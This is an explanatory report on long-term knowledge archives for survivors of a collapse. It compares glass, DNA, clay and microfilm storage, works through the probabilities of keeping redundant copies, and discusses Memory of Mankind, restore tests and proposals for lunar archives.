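The lifetime figure for Project Silica's glass plates does not account for mechanical stress or chemical corrosion, as Richard Black, who led the project, acknowledges in *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years* (Dumé, 2026). Doris Möncke, a glass chemist who was not involved, expects the plates to last as long as nobody melts them, breaks them or leaves them "forgotten in a damp basement", according to Scientific American's *Robot libraries filled with tiny glass 'books' could store data for millennia*. Water slowly draws sodium out of ordinary glass and clouds the surface. Fire burns paper and melts film,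 but may strengthen clay.

People also destroy records, sometimes only to reuse the material. In the 13th century, a scribe scraped works by Archimedes off some parchment and reused it for a prayer book. Survivors might melt down nickel discs or use glass plates as small window panes. If fire, flood, theft and reuse together destroyed one store in 1,000 each year, a given store would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 5,000. Beyond a few thousand years, extra copies in different places would protect the contents better than a tougher material.

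### How Project Silica writes in glass

Project Silica is the best-documented attempt at a storage medium that is both dense and durable. Earlier work had mostly improved one measure at a time, but Allison and colleagues used a complete system to write, store and recover data. They used two kinds of glass and made a different kind of mark in each.

In both, a laser fires pulses lasting femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second. A lens focuses each pulse at a chosen depth, where it alters a tiny spot, or voxel, without damaging the glass above. The machine fills one layer with voxels about half a micrometre apart, then moves to another depth. Each voxel gives off a little light as it forms, which the machine uses to adjust the laser as it writes.

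Fused silica is a very pure glass that only a few suppliers make. Writing each voxel in it takes two pulses. The first opens a tiny void, and the second stretches it in a direction that depends on the light's polarization, the direction in which its waves vibrate. The researchers use eight directions, so each voxel stores three bits. They found that the first pulse's polarization makes no difference, so they could split each pulse, using part of it to finish one voxel and the rest to start another. This nearly halves the number of pulses needed.

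Borosilicate is the cheaper glass used in cookware and oven doors. A single pulse slightly changes the speed at which light passes through the spot it hits, called a voxel, and the pulse's energy sets the size of the change. With four levels of change, each voxel stores two bits.

| | Fused silica | Borosilicate |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in a plate 2 mm thick | 301 | 258 |
| Bits per voxel | 3 | 2 |
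| Data per cubic millimetre | 1.59 gigabits | 0.678 gigabits |
| Capacity of a plate 12 cm square | 4.84 terabytes | 2.02 terabytes |
| Writing speed with one beam | 25.6 megabits a second | 18.4 megabits a second |
| Time to fill the plate with one beam | About 17 days | About 10 days |
| Energy per bit | 10.1 nanojoules | 8.85 nanojoules |
| Heated in the 2026 ageing tests | No | Yes |

At 25.6 million bits a second, the laser takes 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days, to fill a 4.8-terabyte plate, which holds 38.4 trillion bits. The laser fires 10 million pulses a second, so at three bits per voxel it could write 30 million bits a second if none were needed for error correction.

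News reports often mix up the two glasses. Dumé's article opens by attributing fused silica's 4.8-terabyte capacity to the single-pulse marks used in borosilicate. Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) pairs that capacity with a speed of 65.9 megabits a second, which the team reached in borosilicate with four beams. The popular summary, 4.8 terabytes for 10,000 years, combines fused silica's capacity with an ageing test on borosilicate. Fused silica may well last longer, since it softens at a much higher temperature, but the test did not show that.

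A full fused silica plate holds about as much data per unit of volume as a new tape cartridge. Its advantage is that it lasts longer, but it is much slower to write. An LTO-10 drive records 1.44 terabytes an hour, 125 times as fast as one beam in fused silica. Copying the world's 60 terabytes of books would take two days on tape. On glass, it would take about seven months using one beam and 13 plates of fused silica, or about three months using four beams and 30 plates of borosilicate. That is far too slow for a data centre but acceptable for an archive written only once.

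### Reading the glass, and why there is no product

A plate reader focuses a microscope on one layer at a time and photographs it. For fused silica, the reader shines circularly polarized light through the glass and takes three images, which show the direction of each voxel. For borosilicate, a phase-contrast microscope turns small delays in the light into differences in brightness. Neighbouring layers interfere more in this glass, so the reader photographs each layer at two depths and compares the images. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* says that the borosilicate reader needs only one camera, while earlier readers needed three or four.

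Software then cleans and aligns the images. A neural network estimates which symbol each voxel holds, and the computer converts the symbols to bits. An error-correcting code uses spare bits to fix the wrong estimates. The team wrote the same data on three plates and recovered all of it in each of 37 readings. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, they told a sceptical referee that their densities were not theoretical, because they had written data through the full depth of the glass and recovered all of it.

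Another referee thought people far in the future were more likely to be able to read the data because reading is simpler than writing. This is an advantage for a backup, since a society with good microscopes, digital cameras and computers might build a reader even if it couldn't build the laser. It would still need to know how the code works, and it could not read the data by hand. A full plate of fused silica has about 15 trillion voxels, so a person identifying one every second would need nearly 500,000 years.

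Microsoft finished the research in 2025 and has announced no product, so planners cannot yet order plates and readers as they would order tape. Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, says the path to a product is "gated only by the laser". Customers would judge a writing device by how much data it records per dollar of equipment, and femtosecond lasers are still too slow for their price. Tom's Hardware reports that faster lasers with more beams could speed up writing 20 times in the best case, cutting the writing time from 17 days to less than one. Dumé says capacity would also have to grow, but Black argues that anything above one terabyte per plate brings little benefit. A company would also have to choose between the two types of glass.

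### 5D glass and DNA

Project Silica grew out of work at the University of Southampton on "5D" glass. The five dimensions are a voxel's three coordinates, plus the direction and strength of its effect on polarized light. Optica's *High-Speed Laser Writing Method Could Pack 500 Terabytes of Data* (2021) describes a CD-sized glass disc that could hold 500 terabytes, though the Southampton researchers had written only 5 gigabytes. At their speed of 230 kilobytes a second, filling the disc would have taken about 69 years, but they expected parallel beams to reduce that to 60 days. HotHardware's *SPhotonix Touts 5D Glass Storage To Preserve Data For Billions Of Years* covers a company that now promotes the technology. The figure of billions of years can only be an extrapolation, and like the 10³¹ years for borosilicate, it doesn't account for the damage a piece of glass is likely to suffer.

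DNA storage could be far denser. A machine makes short DNA strands that encode data in the order of four types of chemical unit, called bases, and a sequencer reads that order back. Tom's Hardware reports that the company Atlas Data Storage claims to fit 60 petabytes (60,000 terabytes) into 60 cubic inches, about a litre. *Tiny DNA capsules could one day hold 50 PB each* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes capsules that hold 100 terabytes, more than enough for the world's books. The announcement gave no reading or writing speed and no price for the drive.

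Price is a serious obstacle to DNA storage. *DNA Data storage for long term digital preservation* cites a forecast by Twist, a maker of synthetic DNA, that the cost would fall below $1,000 a terabyte within a few years. Even that would be about 100 times the price of tape. Lauhoff and Shahidi call DNA storage "slow and expensive" and see no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash within ten years. In *Everpure founder Colgrove takes glass half full approach to future archive technologies* (Fay, 2026), John Colgrove also doubts that DNA will deliver its promised benefits. Lauhoff and Shahidi work for IBM, which sells tape, and Colgrove's company sells flash systems, so none of them is neutral. They are also thinking mainly of data centres, which must store huge amounts cheaply. A backup of civilization might need only a few capsules, and its owner could tolerate a high price and a slow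 machine.

DNA's lifetime is hard to check because well-sealed DNA decays too slowly at room temperature for anyone to measure enough damage. Landsman (2023) therefore treats an Arrhenius extrapolation as unavoidable. *DNA Stability Evaluation Method for DNA Data Storage Containment Systems* (Landsman, 2025) describes heating strands at several temperatures, measuring how often they break, and extrapolating the break rate to 25°C. A strand twice as long has twice as many places to break, so its half-life is half as long. DNA in fossils, which is not protected by a sealed, dry capsule, has an estimated half-life of roughly 500 years. At that rate, about one strand in 1,000 would be intact after 5,000 years. An archive could still be readable if it began with many thousands of copies of each strand, but the copies would take up space.

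DNA has at least passed a restore test. A team at Temple University encoded the *Diamond Sutra*, and independent researchers recovered the whole text without an error, according to Temple University (2026). Reading the DNA took a modern laboratory, whereas anyone who reads classical Chinese can read the copy from 868. The Library of Congress has put DNA in a time capsule due to open in 2276, with decoding instructions on a small chip, according to Artdaily (2026). The instructions will be useful only if the chip is easier to read than the DNA by then.

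### Density against ease of reading

As a rule, the more a medium holds, the more technology its readers need. A person can read a page of large print by eye. Shrinking the page a hundredfold in width and height fits 10,000 pages in the same space, but the reader then needs a microscope. Storing the text digitally makes room for billions more, but the reader then needs a computer and an exact description of the encoding.

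Damage also does more harm to dense data. A scratch across a printed page may remove a few words, which the reader can often work out from the rest of the sentence. In a compressed file, damage can make everything after it unreadable. Error correction prevents this up to a limit, but only for people who know how to apply it.

Tadic warns that a storage medium might still work in 500 years when no software can open the files on it. Tadic recommends that archivists keep converting old files to newer formats, because digital preservation "can't be 'store and ignore'". That is good advice for a national library, but after a collapse there may be no archivists. Planners should therefore use plain text and simple uncompressed images, and print a description of both formats that people can read without a computer.

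Some designs trade density for easier reading. *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures* proposes storing data in durable glass as QR patterns that can be read directly. QR codes follow a published standard that would fit in a short printed manual, and decoding them would not require a neural network.

### A layered archive

An archive can avoid having to choose one level of density by combining several, with instructions in each layer for reading the next:

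| Layer | What readers need | Room | What to put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large print and drawings | Eyes | One page per A4 plate | What the archive is, how to make and use a lens, and the most urgent instructions |
| Tiny print | A simple microscope | 10,000 pages per A4 plate | Practical manuals in many languages, and how to build a reader for the data |
| Digital data | A microscope with a camera, a computer and the code | Terabytes | Whole libraries, recordings, software and scientific data |

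About 20 large plates of fired clay or etched metal would be enough for the top layer. The drawings should show a person looking through a lens at the tiny print. Letters that shrink gradually along a line, as on the face of the Rosetta Disk, would also show that the print needs magnifying, even to someone who can't read the language.

The middle layer is the most useful. At a hundredth of normal size, 500 pages of instructions in 20 languages would fit on one A4 plate. A letter two millimetres high would shrink to 20 micrometres, but the one-millimetre glass bead, which magnifies 330 times, would make it look nearly seven millimetres high. Because a bead shows only a small area, readers would probably copy the important pages by hand. Etched nickel and microfilm are both suitable and can be ordered today.

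The digital layer should hold nothing that people need before they have computers. Until somebody sells glass plates, film is probably the best choice for data that may go unread for centuries, because the device that reads it is essentially a scanner. The middle layer has to explain the optics, the code, the error correction and the file formats. It should also include printed copies of several pages from the digital layer and state exactly where each is stored there. Engineers could use these pages to check their reading device or to train a neural network to recognize the recorded marks.

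A restore test should check each layer separately. For the top two, planners could give the plates to people who have never heard of the project and see whether they notice the tiny print, make a lens and follow one of the instructions. For the digital layer, engineering students should try to recover a picture using only the manual in the middle layer and parts from an electronics shop. If they need help from the people who designed the code, the manual is incomplete.

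## Keeping copies on Earth that survivors can find and use

An archive that works in the laboratory is no help to survivors if its only copy is under a collapsed building or nobody remembers where it is. Germany uses a single strong vault. According to Hankmann, in *Missing Link*, it keeps microfilm of historical documents in more than 1,600 containers in the Barbarastollen, a tunnel in an old mine near Freiburg that runs about 400 metres into the mountain. A planner could instead spend the money on many ordinary copies and expect to lose most of them.

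### One vault or many copies

Let *p* be the chance that survivors can use a given copy when they need it. This has to cover everything that could go wrong. For example, if a copy has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, a 40 per cent chance that someone then finds it, and a 50 per cent chance that the finder can read it, *p* is 10 per cent. If there are *n* copies and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one is usable is:

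1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 copies has a 10 per cent chance of being usable, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. The chance that at least one is usable is therefore about 88 per cent, which few single vaults could match.

Now suppose that half the time a shared cause, such as a war across the whole region, destroys every copy. The 88 per cent applies only to the other half, so the overall chance falls to about 44 per cent. Adding copies in the same region could never raise it above 50 per cent. Spreading them over several regions is much better, as the table shows. In the table, each region has an independent 50 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys everything in it.

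| Arrangement | Chance that at least one copy is usable |
|---|---|
| 20 copies in one region | 44 per cent |
| 40 copies in one region | 49 per cent |
| 10 copies in each of two regions | 55 per cent |
| 5 copies in each of four regions | 60 per cent |
| 1 copy in each of 20 regions | 64 per cent |

Moving half the copies to a second region helps more than doubling the number of copies. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues use a more detailed model of computer archives and likewise find that extra copies do little good unless the copies also become more independent.

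Copies need more than distance to be independent of each other. On 11 September 2001, the attack on New York destroyed a data centre, and a second centre across the river took over as planned. But staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually stopped because it could not run unattended. Baker and colleagues also warn that if one organization controls every copy, a single mistake can damage them all. A bankruptcy could have the same effect.

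A planner should therefore vary the owners and the media as well as the regions. Schools could keep copies on paper, museums on fired clay, and a mine on microfilm, so that no single flood, fire or budget cut would affect them all. At a few cents a page, 20 paper copies of the example town's 1,000 pages would cost perhaps $1,000. A strong vault makes more sense for things that are expensive to copy or need special conditions, such as frozen seeds, and for copies meant for readers so far in the future that no ordinary building would last until then.

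### Libraries that repair one another's copies

Librarians have long protected books by buying many copies, spreading them around the world and lending them to one another. LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a Stanford programme that applies the same method to online journals. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes a trial that began in 1999 and involved about 50 libraries. Each library used an ordinary computer to collect its own copy of the journals it subscribed to. A suitable computer cost less than $1,000 in 2003.

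The computers check their copies by voting:

1. Typically every three months, according to *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, a library's computer chooses a random sample of others that hold the same journal and sends them a random number.
2. Each of them combines the number with its own copy to calculate a short code. Identical copies give the same code, and the new number stops a computer that has lost its copy from sending an old answer.
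3. If nearly all the codes match the first library's own, its copy is sound. If nearly all differ, its computer fetches a replacement from one of the others and checks again.
4. If the vote is divided, the computer alerts a person.

Each library has to trust only the majority of the others, not any particular one. *2 P2P or Not 2 P2P?* describes this mutual distrust as essential, because otherwise one failure could spread and destroy every copy. In simulations by Maniatis and colleagues, an attacker who suddenly gained control of a third of the computers and kept attacking could raise the chance of a reader seeing a damaged copy by at most a further 3.5 per cent.

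Regular repair makes it much more likely that at least one copy will survive. If each library has a 5 per cent chance of losing its copy in any year, a copy has about a 10 per cent chance of lasting 45 years without repairs. With 20 such copies, the chance that at least one survives is the 88 per cent calculated above. If the libraries replaced every lost copy within a year, all 20 would have to disappear in the same year for none to survive, which is very unlikely without a shared cause.

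LOCKSS depends on electricity and the internet, so it can keep copies in good condition only until a collapse. Holders of paper copies could do something similar by hand. Once a year, each could check that the book was complete and dry, and ask another holder to copy any missing pages. After a collapse, neighbouring towns could continue this by messenger. The Long Now Foundation has also adopted the LOCKSS principle for its Rosetta Disk, according to Momméja, and has distributed duplicates around the world.

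### The BBC's unreadable discs

Even hundreds of copies can become unreadable at once if they all need the same kind of machine. In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, by publishing a new survey of life in Britain. About a million people took part, many of them schoolchildren who wrote about their own areas. The BBC put the results on two 12-inch laser discs, which worked only with a special player and a suitable microcomputer. The equipment cost around £5,000, so many of the schools that had contributed could not afford it.

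By 2002 the discs were mostly in good condition, but so few working players were left that almost nobody could read them. Baker and colleagues list 12-inch laser discs among the media that people could still read if they could find a suitable machine. The original Domesday Book was still legible to anyone who had learned its abbreviated Latin.

Several groups then rescued the modern survey. Researchers at the universities of Leeds and Michigan copied the data from a surviving player and wrote an emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one. Another team, which included people from the original project, found the master videotapes and made better copies of the pictures from them. A programmer, Adrian Pearce, worked out how the discs stored their data and put much of it on a website, but the site disappeared after he died in 2008. The BBC published the local material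 online in 2011.

The rescuers had working players, the master tapes, modern computers and some of the original engineers, but survivors of a collapse would have none of these. A printed copy of the text would have avoided the problem for everything except the pictures and film.

### Memory of Mankind

Memory of Mankind, an Austrian project, puts text and pictures on ceramic tablets that people can read without machines. The ceramicist Martin Kunze started it in 2012 and stores the tablets in the Hallstatt salt mine, where people have dug salt for about 7,000 years. Some tablets have colour pictures. Others have text so small that five lines fit into a millimetre, but readers need only a lens that magnifies ten times. According to Memory of Mankind's *How is information kept legible for 1 million years*, a text tablet 20 centimetres square holds up to five million characters, or about five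 400-page books. The example town's 1,000 pages would fit on half a tablet.

The Memory of Mankind archive has three sources of content. The first is meant to be automatic, to reduce bias, and would include daily editorials from major newspapers in every country. The second is institutions, which have contributed doctoral theses, prize-winning work and descriptions of nuclear waste sites. The third is the public, who can submit text for free. People can also pay for their own tablet, which helps fund the project, and many of these tablets record weddings and birthdays. The project says that some institutions, including UNESCO, worried at first that weddings would fill the archive. Linguists replied that many accounts of the same kind of event, in different languages, are ideal for deciphering a forgotten language.

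Kunze also chooses material himself. Deutsche Welle's *Ein Archiv für die Ewigkeit* (2023) shows him adding pages from a metalworking apprentice's 1950s training diary. These pages might interest survivors more than anything else in the mine. After about ten years, visitors could still see only a few clay boxes in the mine.

*Memory of Mankind* (Brown, 2013) explains that the project makes two copies of each paid tablet, buries one and gives the other to the contributor. This is a cheap way to spread copies among many owners, but each contributor has only one tablet, so the only complete collection is in the mine. Text contributed for free is not duplicated in this way.

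Salt in the mine flows into any empty space, at about two centimetres a year by the project's figures, and will eventually seal the archive, protecting the tablets. The American Ceramic Society's *Ceramic tablets may help preserve the world’s knowledge for future generations* reports that Kunze expected to have about 40 years to finish before that happened.

Archaeology at Hallstatt supports the claim that salt preserves things well, but it also shows how well the mountain can hide them. Natural History Museum Vienna's *The salt mine in prehistoric times* explains that the ancient miners' chambers closed up naturally, except in rare cases where material washed in from above and interfered. In 2026 the museum's archaeologists found a system of Iron Age chambers that extends for 300 metres, with each chamber about 25 metres wide and 20 metres high. Múlt-kor's *Kiterjedt vaskori bányarendszert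 fedeztek fel a hallstatti sóbányában* (2026) says that they located it with a geological core drill, and that the miners' waste was exceptionally well preserved. The waste had lain undiscovered for some 2,500 years, although the mine was still in use and archaeologists had been studying it for generations.

### Tokens that only an advanced society can use

To help people find the archive again, the project gives contributors small ceramic tokens that serve as maps. Each token shows the outline of the nearby lake and the coastlines of Europe, with lines that cross at Hallstatt. The American Ceramic Society says the project will also bury tokens in strategic places and give some to 50 people who will be responsible for passing them on.

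Memory of Mankind's *How can MOM ever be discovered in the future* explains that the tokens are deliberately difficult to use. Coastlines move, so finders must first date the token, which they can do by thermoluminescence, a laboratory method that measures the time since a ceramic was last very hot. They must then reconstruct the coastline of that date, place it on a map as accurate as one made with satellites, and search the salt with seismic instruments. The project wants to keep out any society less advanced than today's, because it thinks such a society would struggle to understand the archive.

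This makes Memory of Mankind a poor backup for survivors. The project's *What gets selected for MOM* says it "is not a backup of our knowledge", since its finders will know at least as much as people do now. But a village with a hand lens could read the tablets, and a printed address on the token would let its holder go to the mine while the tunnels were still open. The argument for secrecy is that people might smash or carry off an archive they didn't value. That risk is real for a single vault, but a planner with 20 copies could lose some and still have others. Turchin and Denkenberger think the tokens are probably too fragile to last for millions of years.

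The Apkallu Initiative, a proposal described on the interstellar travel website Centauri Dreams, is meant for quite different readers. It assumes that a few small communities survive without cities, farms or libraries and have to start again as hunter-gatherers. Kunze's tablets would suit these readers well if they held practical instructions and were easy to find.

### What nuclear waste planners learned about markers

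Most research on how to mark a place for thousands of years comes from the nuclear industry, which, unlike an archive's builders, wants people to stay away. In 1993 Sandia National Laboratories published advice from two teams of experts, including linguists, anthropologists, astronomers and artists, on markers for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant that had to work for 10,000 years. The plant stores military nuclear waste about 650 metres down in a bed of salt in New Mexico.

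They divided the message into levels, so that a reader who understood only part of it would still get something useful. An archive could use the same levels with a different message:

| Level | At a waste site | At an archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People made this | People made this |
| 2 | It is dangerous | It is useful, and you may open it |
| 3 | What is here, and why you should not dig | What is here, and how to get in |
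| 4 | Detailed records of the waste | A full catalogue and reading instructions |

One team proposed marking a waste site with fields of giant stone thorns and other menacing shapes to convey danger without words. Critics pointed out that such a strange place might attract people, much as tombs attract robbers. Attracting visitors is a serious problem for a waste site but helps an archive, as long as they don't take things. Fired clay gives them less reason to, because a broken tablet is of little use.

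Later plans for the site called for inscriptions in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, with blank space for future translations. The linguist Thomas Sebeok had suggested in 1984 that each message should aim to reach only about three generations and should ask its readers to renew it. Memory of Mankind's *Every 50 years* similarly asks token holders to meet every 50 years, starting in 2070, to consider whether people still know what is in the archive.

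Symbols also need testing on people. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that many people did not recognize the three-bladed radiation sign as a warning. It tested alternatives on 1,650 people in 11 countries before introducing a new sign in 2007. The new sign shows radiating waves, a skull and a running figure. An archive's designers could test a sign for "useful things inside" in the same way, on a much smaller scale.

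In the first decades after a collapse, the best guides to the archive would be people who already knew about it. A planner could put a sign on the door in the local language, list the address in the town's records, and invite every school class to visit. To reach survivors fifty kilometres away, the planner could also put a one-page map in every library and clinic, which would cost very little.

### Teaching a lost language with pictures

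For readers who no longer know today's languages, Memory of Mankind plans to include thousands of pictures of objects and situations, each labelled with the matching words, along with dictionaries and grammars. Memory of Mankind intends these mainly for future linguists. Lessons for ordinary readers would have to introduce the language more gradually:

1. **Objects.** Show several different pots above the word "pot". With only one picture, a reader could think the word meant "round", "brown" or "cooking". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this difficulty famous in 1960.
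2. **Numbers.** Put one dot beside "1" and "one", two dots beside "2" and "two", and so on. Then show two pots and three pots.
3. **Actions.** Show the same woman filling a pot, boiling it and drinking from it, with a short sentence under each picture.
4. **Relations.** Use pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a pot on a fire and a pot beside it.
5. **Instructions.** Repeat the known words in a real task, such as making water safe, and let the reader check the result.

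Survivors can misunderstand the order of the pictures. If a strip shows a man drinking dirty water and then falling ill, someone who reads from right to left would see a sick man drink the water and recover. Numbering the pictures with dots would help, as would a background detail that changes in only one direction, such as a candle burning down.

There is some evidence that this approach can work. Hans Ørberg's textbook *Lingua Latina per se Illustrata* teaches Latin entirely in Latin, using pictures and words the reader has already met. Many students have learned from it, but most of them knew a related language and had a teacher. Someone who had never seen writing would find learning this way much harder. Pictures also can't show how a word sounds, though readers could follow instructions without knowing how to pronounce them.

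The archive must also explain how to read the object. According to the Rosetta Project, its disk stores pictures of pages, so readers do not have to decode a file format. People can lose track of what records contain even sooner than they lose the language. Baker and colleagues describe a company that closed a research laboratory and saved its projects on tape. When other researchers wanted some of the data, nobody knew what was on which tape, and there was too much data to make a new index. Every copy of an archive should therefore have a contents list on its outer surface, and each tablet or volume should have its own number and title.

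### A restore test for knowledge

Archive builders can check most of this now with a restore test, in which observers record how far a group gets with only the archive and simple tools. The participants should resemble the intended readers, should not already know the answers, and have to hand over their phones. Observers should step in only to prevent an injury.

For the example town's 1,000 pages, a weekend test for groups of five might look like this:

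| Stage | Task | What observers record | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Locate the store from its marker or map | Time, wrong places searched | 3 hours |
| Open | Take out the contents with hand tools | Time, items broken | 1 hour, nothing unreadable |
| Search | Find the pages on safe water and on lime | Time, wrong pages used | 20 minutes each |
| Understand | Explain the steps and dangers to a newcomer | Errors and omissions | No dangerous error |
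| Do | Treat 10 litres of pond water and burn a small batch of lime | Time, failed attempts, quality | Water passes a laboratory test; lime reacts with water |

The pass marks are suggestions, and a planner should publish them before the test. Nobody should drink the water until the laboratory has checked it, and the group needs goggles because fresh lime can blind people.

European rules for medicine leaflets offer a tested standard for the search and understanding stages. A leaflet passes if 90 per cent of test readers can find a given piece of information and 90 per cent of those can show they understand it. In a test with 20 readers, at least 16 must answer each question correctly. An archive that explains drug doses or poisonous plants should meet at least this standard.

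A second set of groups should attempt the same tasks without the archive. If seven groups out of ten make safe water with it and six out of ten do so without it, the archive's pages on water have added very little. This comparison directly measures the difference the archive makes, which almost nothing else in the field does. Small tests can still mislead, because even if all ten groups succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

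Planners can test an archive by imitating some of the difficulties that readers in the year 3000 would face. For example, they could give English speakers an archive in Georgian, which has its own alphabet, with only the picture lessons to help them. These readers would still share modern habits with the archive's makers, such as following arrows, so success would only be encouraging, whereas failure would show that the lessons don't work. Planners could also ask people in the nearest town every few years whether they know where the archive is.

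No knowledge archive appears to have published a test like this. Memory of Mankind, the Long Now Foundation and GitHub have all explained how people should be able to read their archives, but none seems to have timed strangers trying to do so. The laboratory that recovered the *Diamond Sutra* from DNA showed that the data was intact, but not that survivors could retrieve it. The closest thing to a full restoration is still ICARDA's withdrawal of seeds from Svalbard, which relied on expert staff. A first test of a knowledge archive would need a few dozen volunteers, some limestone and a weekend.

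## What an archive on the Moon can and cannot do

Testing an archive on the Moon would require building a rocket, landing beside the archive and bringing it home, whereas volunteers can test one in a salt mine over a weekend. People have done something similar once, in November 1969, when the crew of Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, a probe that had been on the Moon for two and a half years, and brought back its camera. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and NASA is aiming for its next crewed landing in 2028, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

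Survivors of a collapse could not fetch an archive from the Moon. By the time their descendants could, they would have steel, computers, rocket fuel and a large educated workforce, which is most of what a backup is supposed to help people regain. Even a durable lunar archive cannot speed up recovery if nobody can fetch it until recovery is nearly complete.

An archive on the Moon could still be useful to people already living there, to historians in a society that had recovered, or to a successor civilization. The historians would probably care more about its literature and languages than its instructions for making lime, but their copy does not have to be on the Moon. Turchin and Denkenberger, who favour the Moon for a successor civilization, think underground bunkers on Earth could preserve information for about a million years, roughly as long as caves have preserved ancient human remains.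 Historians 10,000 years from now could reach a bunker far more easily than a lunar crater.

### Sending the contents back by radio

Robert Shapiro proposed a lunar sanctuary that would hold a full digital and biological backup. It was meant to avoid the retrieval problem by communicating with people on Earth by radio. Turchin and Denkenberger object that anyone with a working receiver could have stored the data on Earth alongside it.

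By a rough calculation, a ten-watt transmitter on the Moon with a dish a metre wide could send at least 5,000 bits a second to a similar dish on Earth. The example town's 1,000 pages, about two megabytes of text, would arrive in less than an hour. But the town would need the dish, a suitable receiver, electricity and a computer, and the computer could have stored the pages in advance. The link would therefore be useful only for replacing lost data or supplying things that nobody in the town had thought to store.

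Turchin and Denkenberger expect the transmitter to fail within several hundred years. People living at the sanctuary, as Shapiro wanted, could repair the transmitter, but only if their settlement could survive without supplies from Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect human survivors to rebuild most of civilization without such help.

### A message that lasts 100 million years

Turchin and Denkenberger instead want to leave a message that another species could find about 100 million years from now and use to recreate humans. Erosion and the movement of the Earth's crust would destroy most traces of civilization long before then. The Moon has no weather or moving plates, so the main threat to an archive there is impacts.

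The smallest impacts wear down exposed surfaces by at least 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres every million years. Turchin and Denkenberger also quote a rate of one millimetre, which would remove 10 centimetres in 100 million years. They recommend about a metre of protection, roughly ten times that depth.

Larger bodies are a greater danger to anything on the surface. Turchin and Denkenberger start from an estimate that about 210,000 bodies weighing around a kilogram hit the Earth each year, and assume a similar rate per square kilometre on the Moon. The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, so each square kilometre is hit about once in 2,430 years. A square 10 metres on each side is a ten-thousandth of that area, so it is hit about once in 24 million years, close to the 25 million they give.

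If the impacts are random, the chance that the square escapes for *t* million years is e^(−*t*/24.3). That is 66 per cent for 10 million years, but less than 2 per cent for 100 million. An archive on an ordinary lander would therefore be very unlikely to reach its intended readers unharmed.

Burying the archive would solve most of this problem. A one-kilogram body makes a crater about a metre wide and probably only about 20 centimetres deep. A crater two metres deep requires a body about a metre across, and only a few dozen of those hit the Earth each year. If they hit the Moon at the same rate per square kilometre, a given spot has well under a 1 per cent chance of being hit by a crater-forming impact that large or larger in 100 million years. Turchin and Denkenberger think burial at one or two metres would also protect a small digital archive from most radiation and temperature changes.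 This depth is realistic, since the Soviet probe Luna 24 drilled about two metres into the Moon in 1976. Lunar Mission One, a crowdfunded project that ran into financial trouble, planned to drill 20 to 100 metres.

### Making the message findable

Burying the archive deeper protects it better but makes it harder to find. Turchin and Denkenberger call the beacon the most important part of the message, because a warning about extinction is most useful early in a civilization's development. Their main proposal is to crash spacecraft into the Moon so that the craters form an obviously artificial pattern pointing to the archive.

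An arrow of craters made by one-tonne projectiles would be easy to see only from nearby. Each crater would be 5 to 10 metres wide, and a species would probably notice them only after it had begun exploring space. To be visible through a one-metre telescope on Earth, each crater would have to be about 500 metres wide. Making one that size would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile weighing many thousands of tonnes, and Turchin and Denkenberger think an arrow would need at least 10 craters.

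They also suggest writing with craters. With dots 10 metres wide, a square kilometre could hold 10,000 bits, or about two thirds of a page of text. If half the dots were craters, this would take 5,000 impacts. A short pictogram is more realistic. The cheaper beacons on their list include lines of stones and strips of aluminium foil that would reflect radar even under dust.

Different parts of the message also suit different sites. A beacon should be near the equator on the side facing Earth, whereas frozen tissue needs the permanent darkness of a polar crater. Turchin and Denkenberger would therefore put the beacon and the most urgent warnings near the equator, with directions to a larger archive near a pole.

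### What to send and what it would cost

Turchin and Denkenberger put the minimum size of the message at about 100 gigabytes. The text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 10 gigabytes, and one human genome takes up 0.7. People's genomes are about 99.9 per cent alike, so each additional person adds about three million differences. If each difference takes five bytes, the differences for 1,000 people would take up 15 gigabytes. That leaves room for about 74,000 books of one megabyte each, or 37 films of two gigabytes each.

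That is enough space for a lot of text but not much film. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a person raised without human culture would not be truly human, so the archive should include long recordings of people living and bringing up children. These recordings could easily fill the remaining space.

Sending a small disc would be fairly cheap. One company quoted about £1.2 million per kilogram for delivery to the Moon, or about £24,000 for a 20-gram disc. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that adding up to a kilogram to a planned mission would cost about $1 million, and that preparing a good message and putting copies on many missions would cost several million. A one-tonne lander built for the purpose could easily cost $1 billion.

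Even a cheap disc would achieve its main purpose only if all of these things happened:

1. A catastrophe kills every human but spares much of the other life on Earth.
2. No later catastrophe of similar size prevents a successor from evolving.
3. A new technological civilization arises, or one arrives from elsewhere.
4. The message survives until then.
5. The new civilization finds it and understands it.
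6. It is able and willing to recreate humans.

If each of the six had a 30 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about one in 1,400. The 30 per cent figure is invented, and probably too high for some of them. Turchin and Denkenberger call the chance of success for a single disc on an ordinary mission "minuscule". They also concede that recreating humans would add less value if another civilization already existed, unless the message helped that civilization avoid extinction.

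The warning may therefore be worth more than the DNA, since the readers could use it without recreating anyone. But nobody yet knows what the warning should describe. Turchin and Denkenberger propose a recorder on the Moon that would receive about 100 kilobytes of news a day, or some 50 pages, and bury its last disc when transmissions stopped. Their doubts about long-lived transmitters apply to this recorder too. If humanity lasted another 1,000 years, someone would have to replace it several times.

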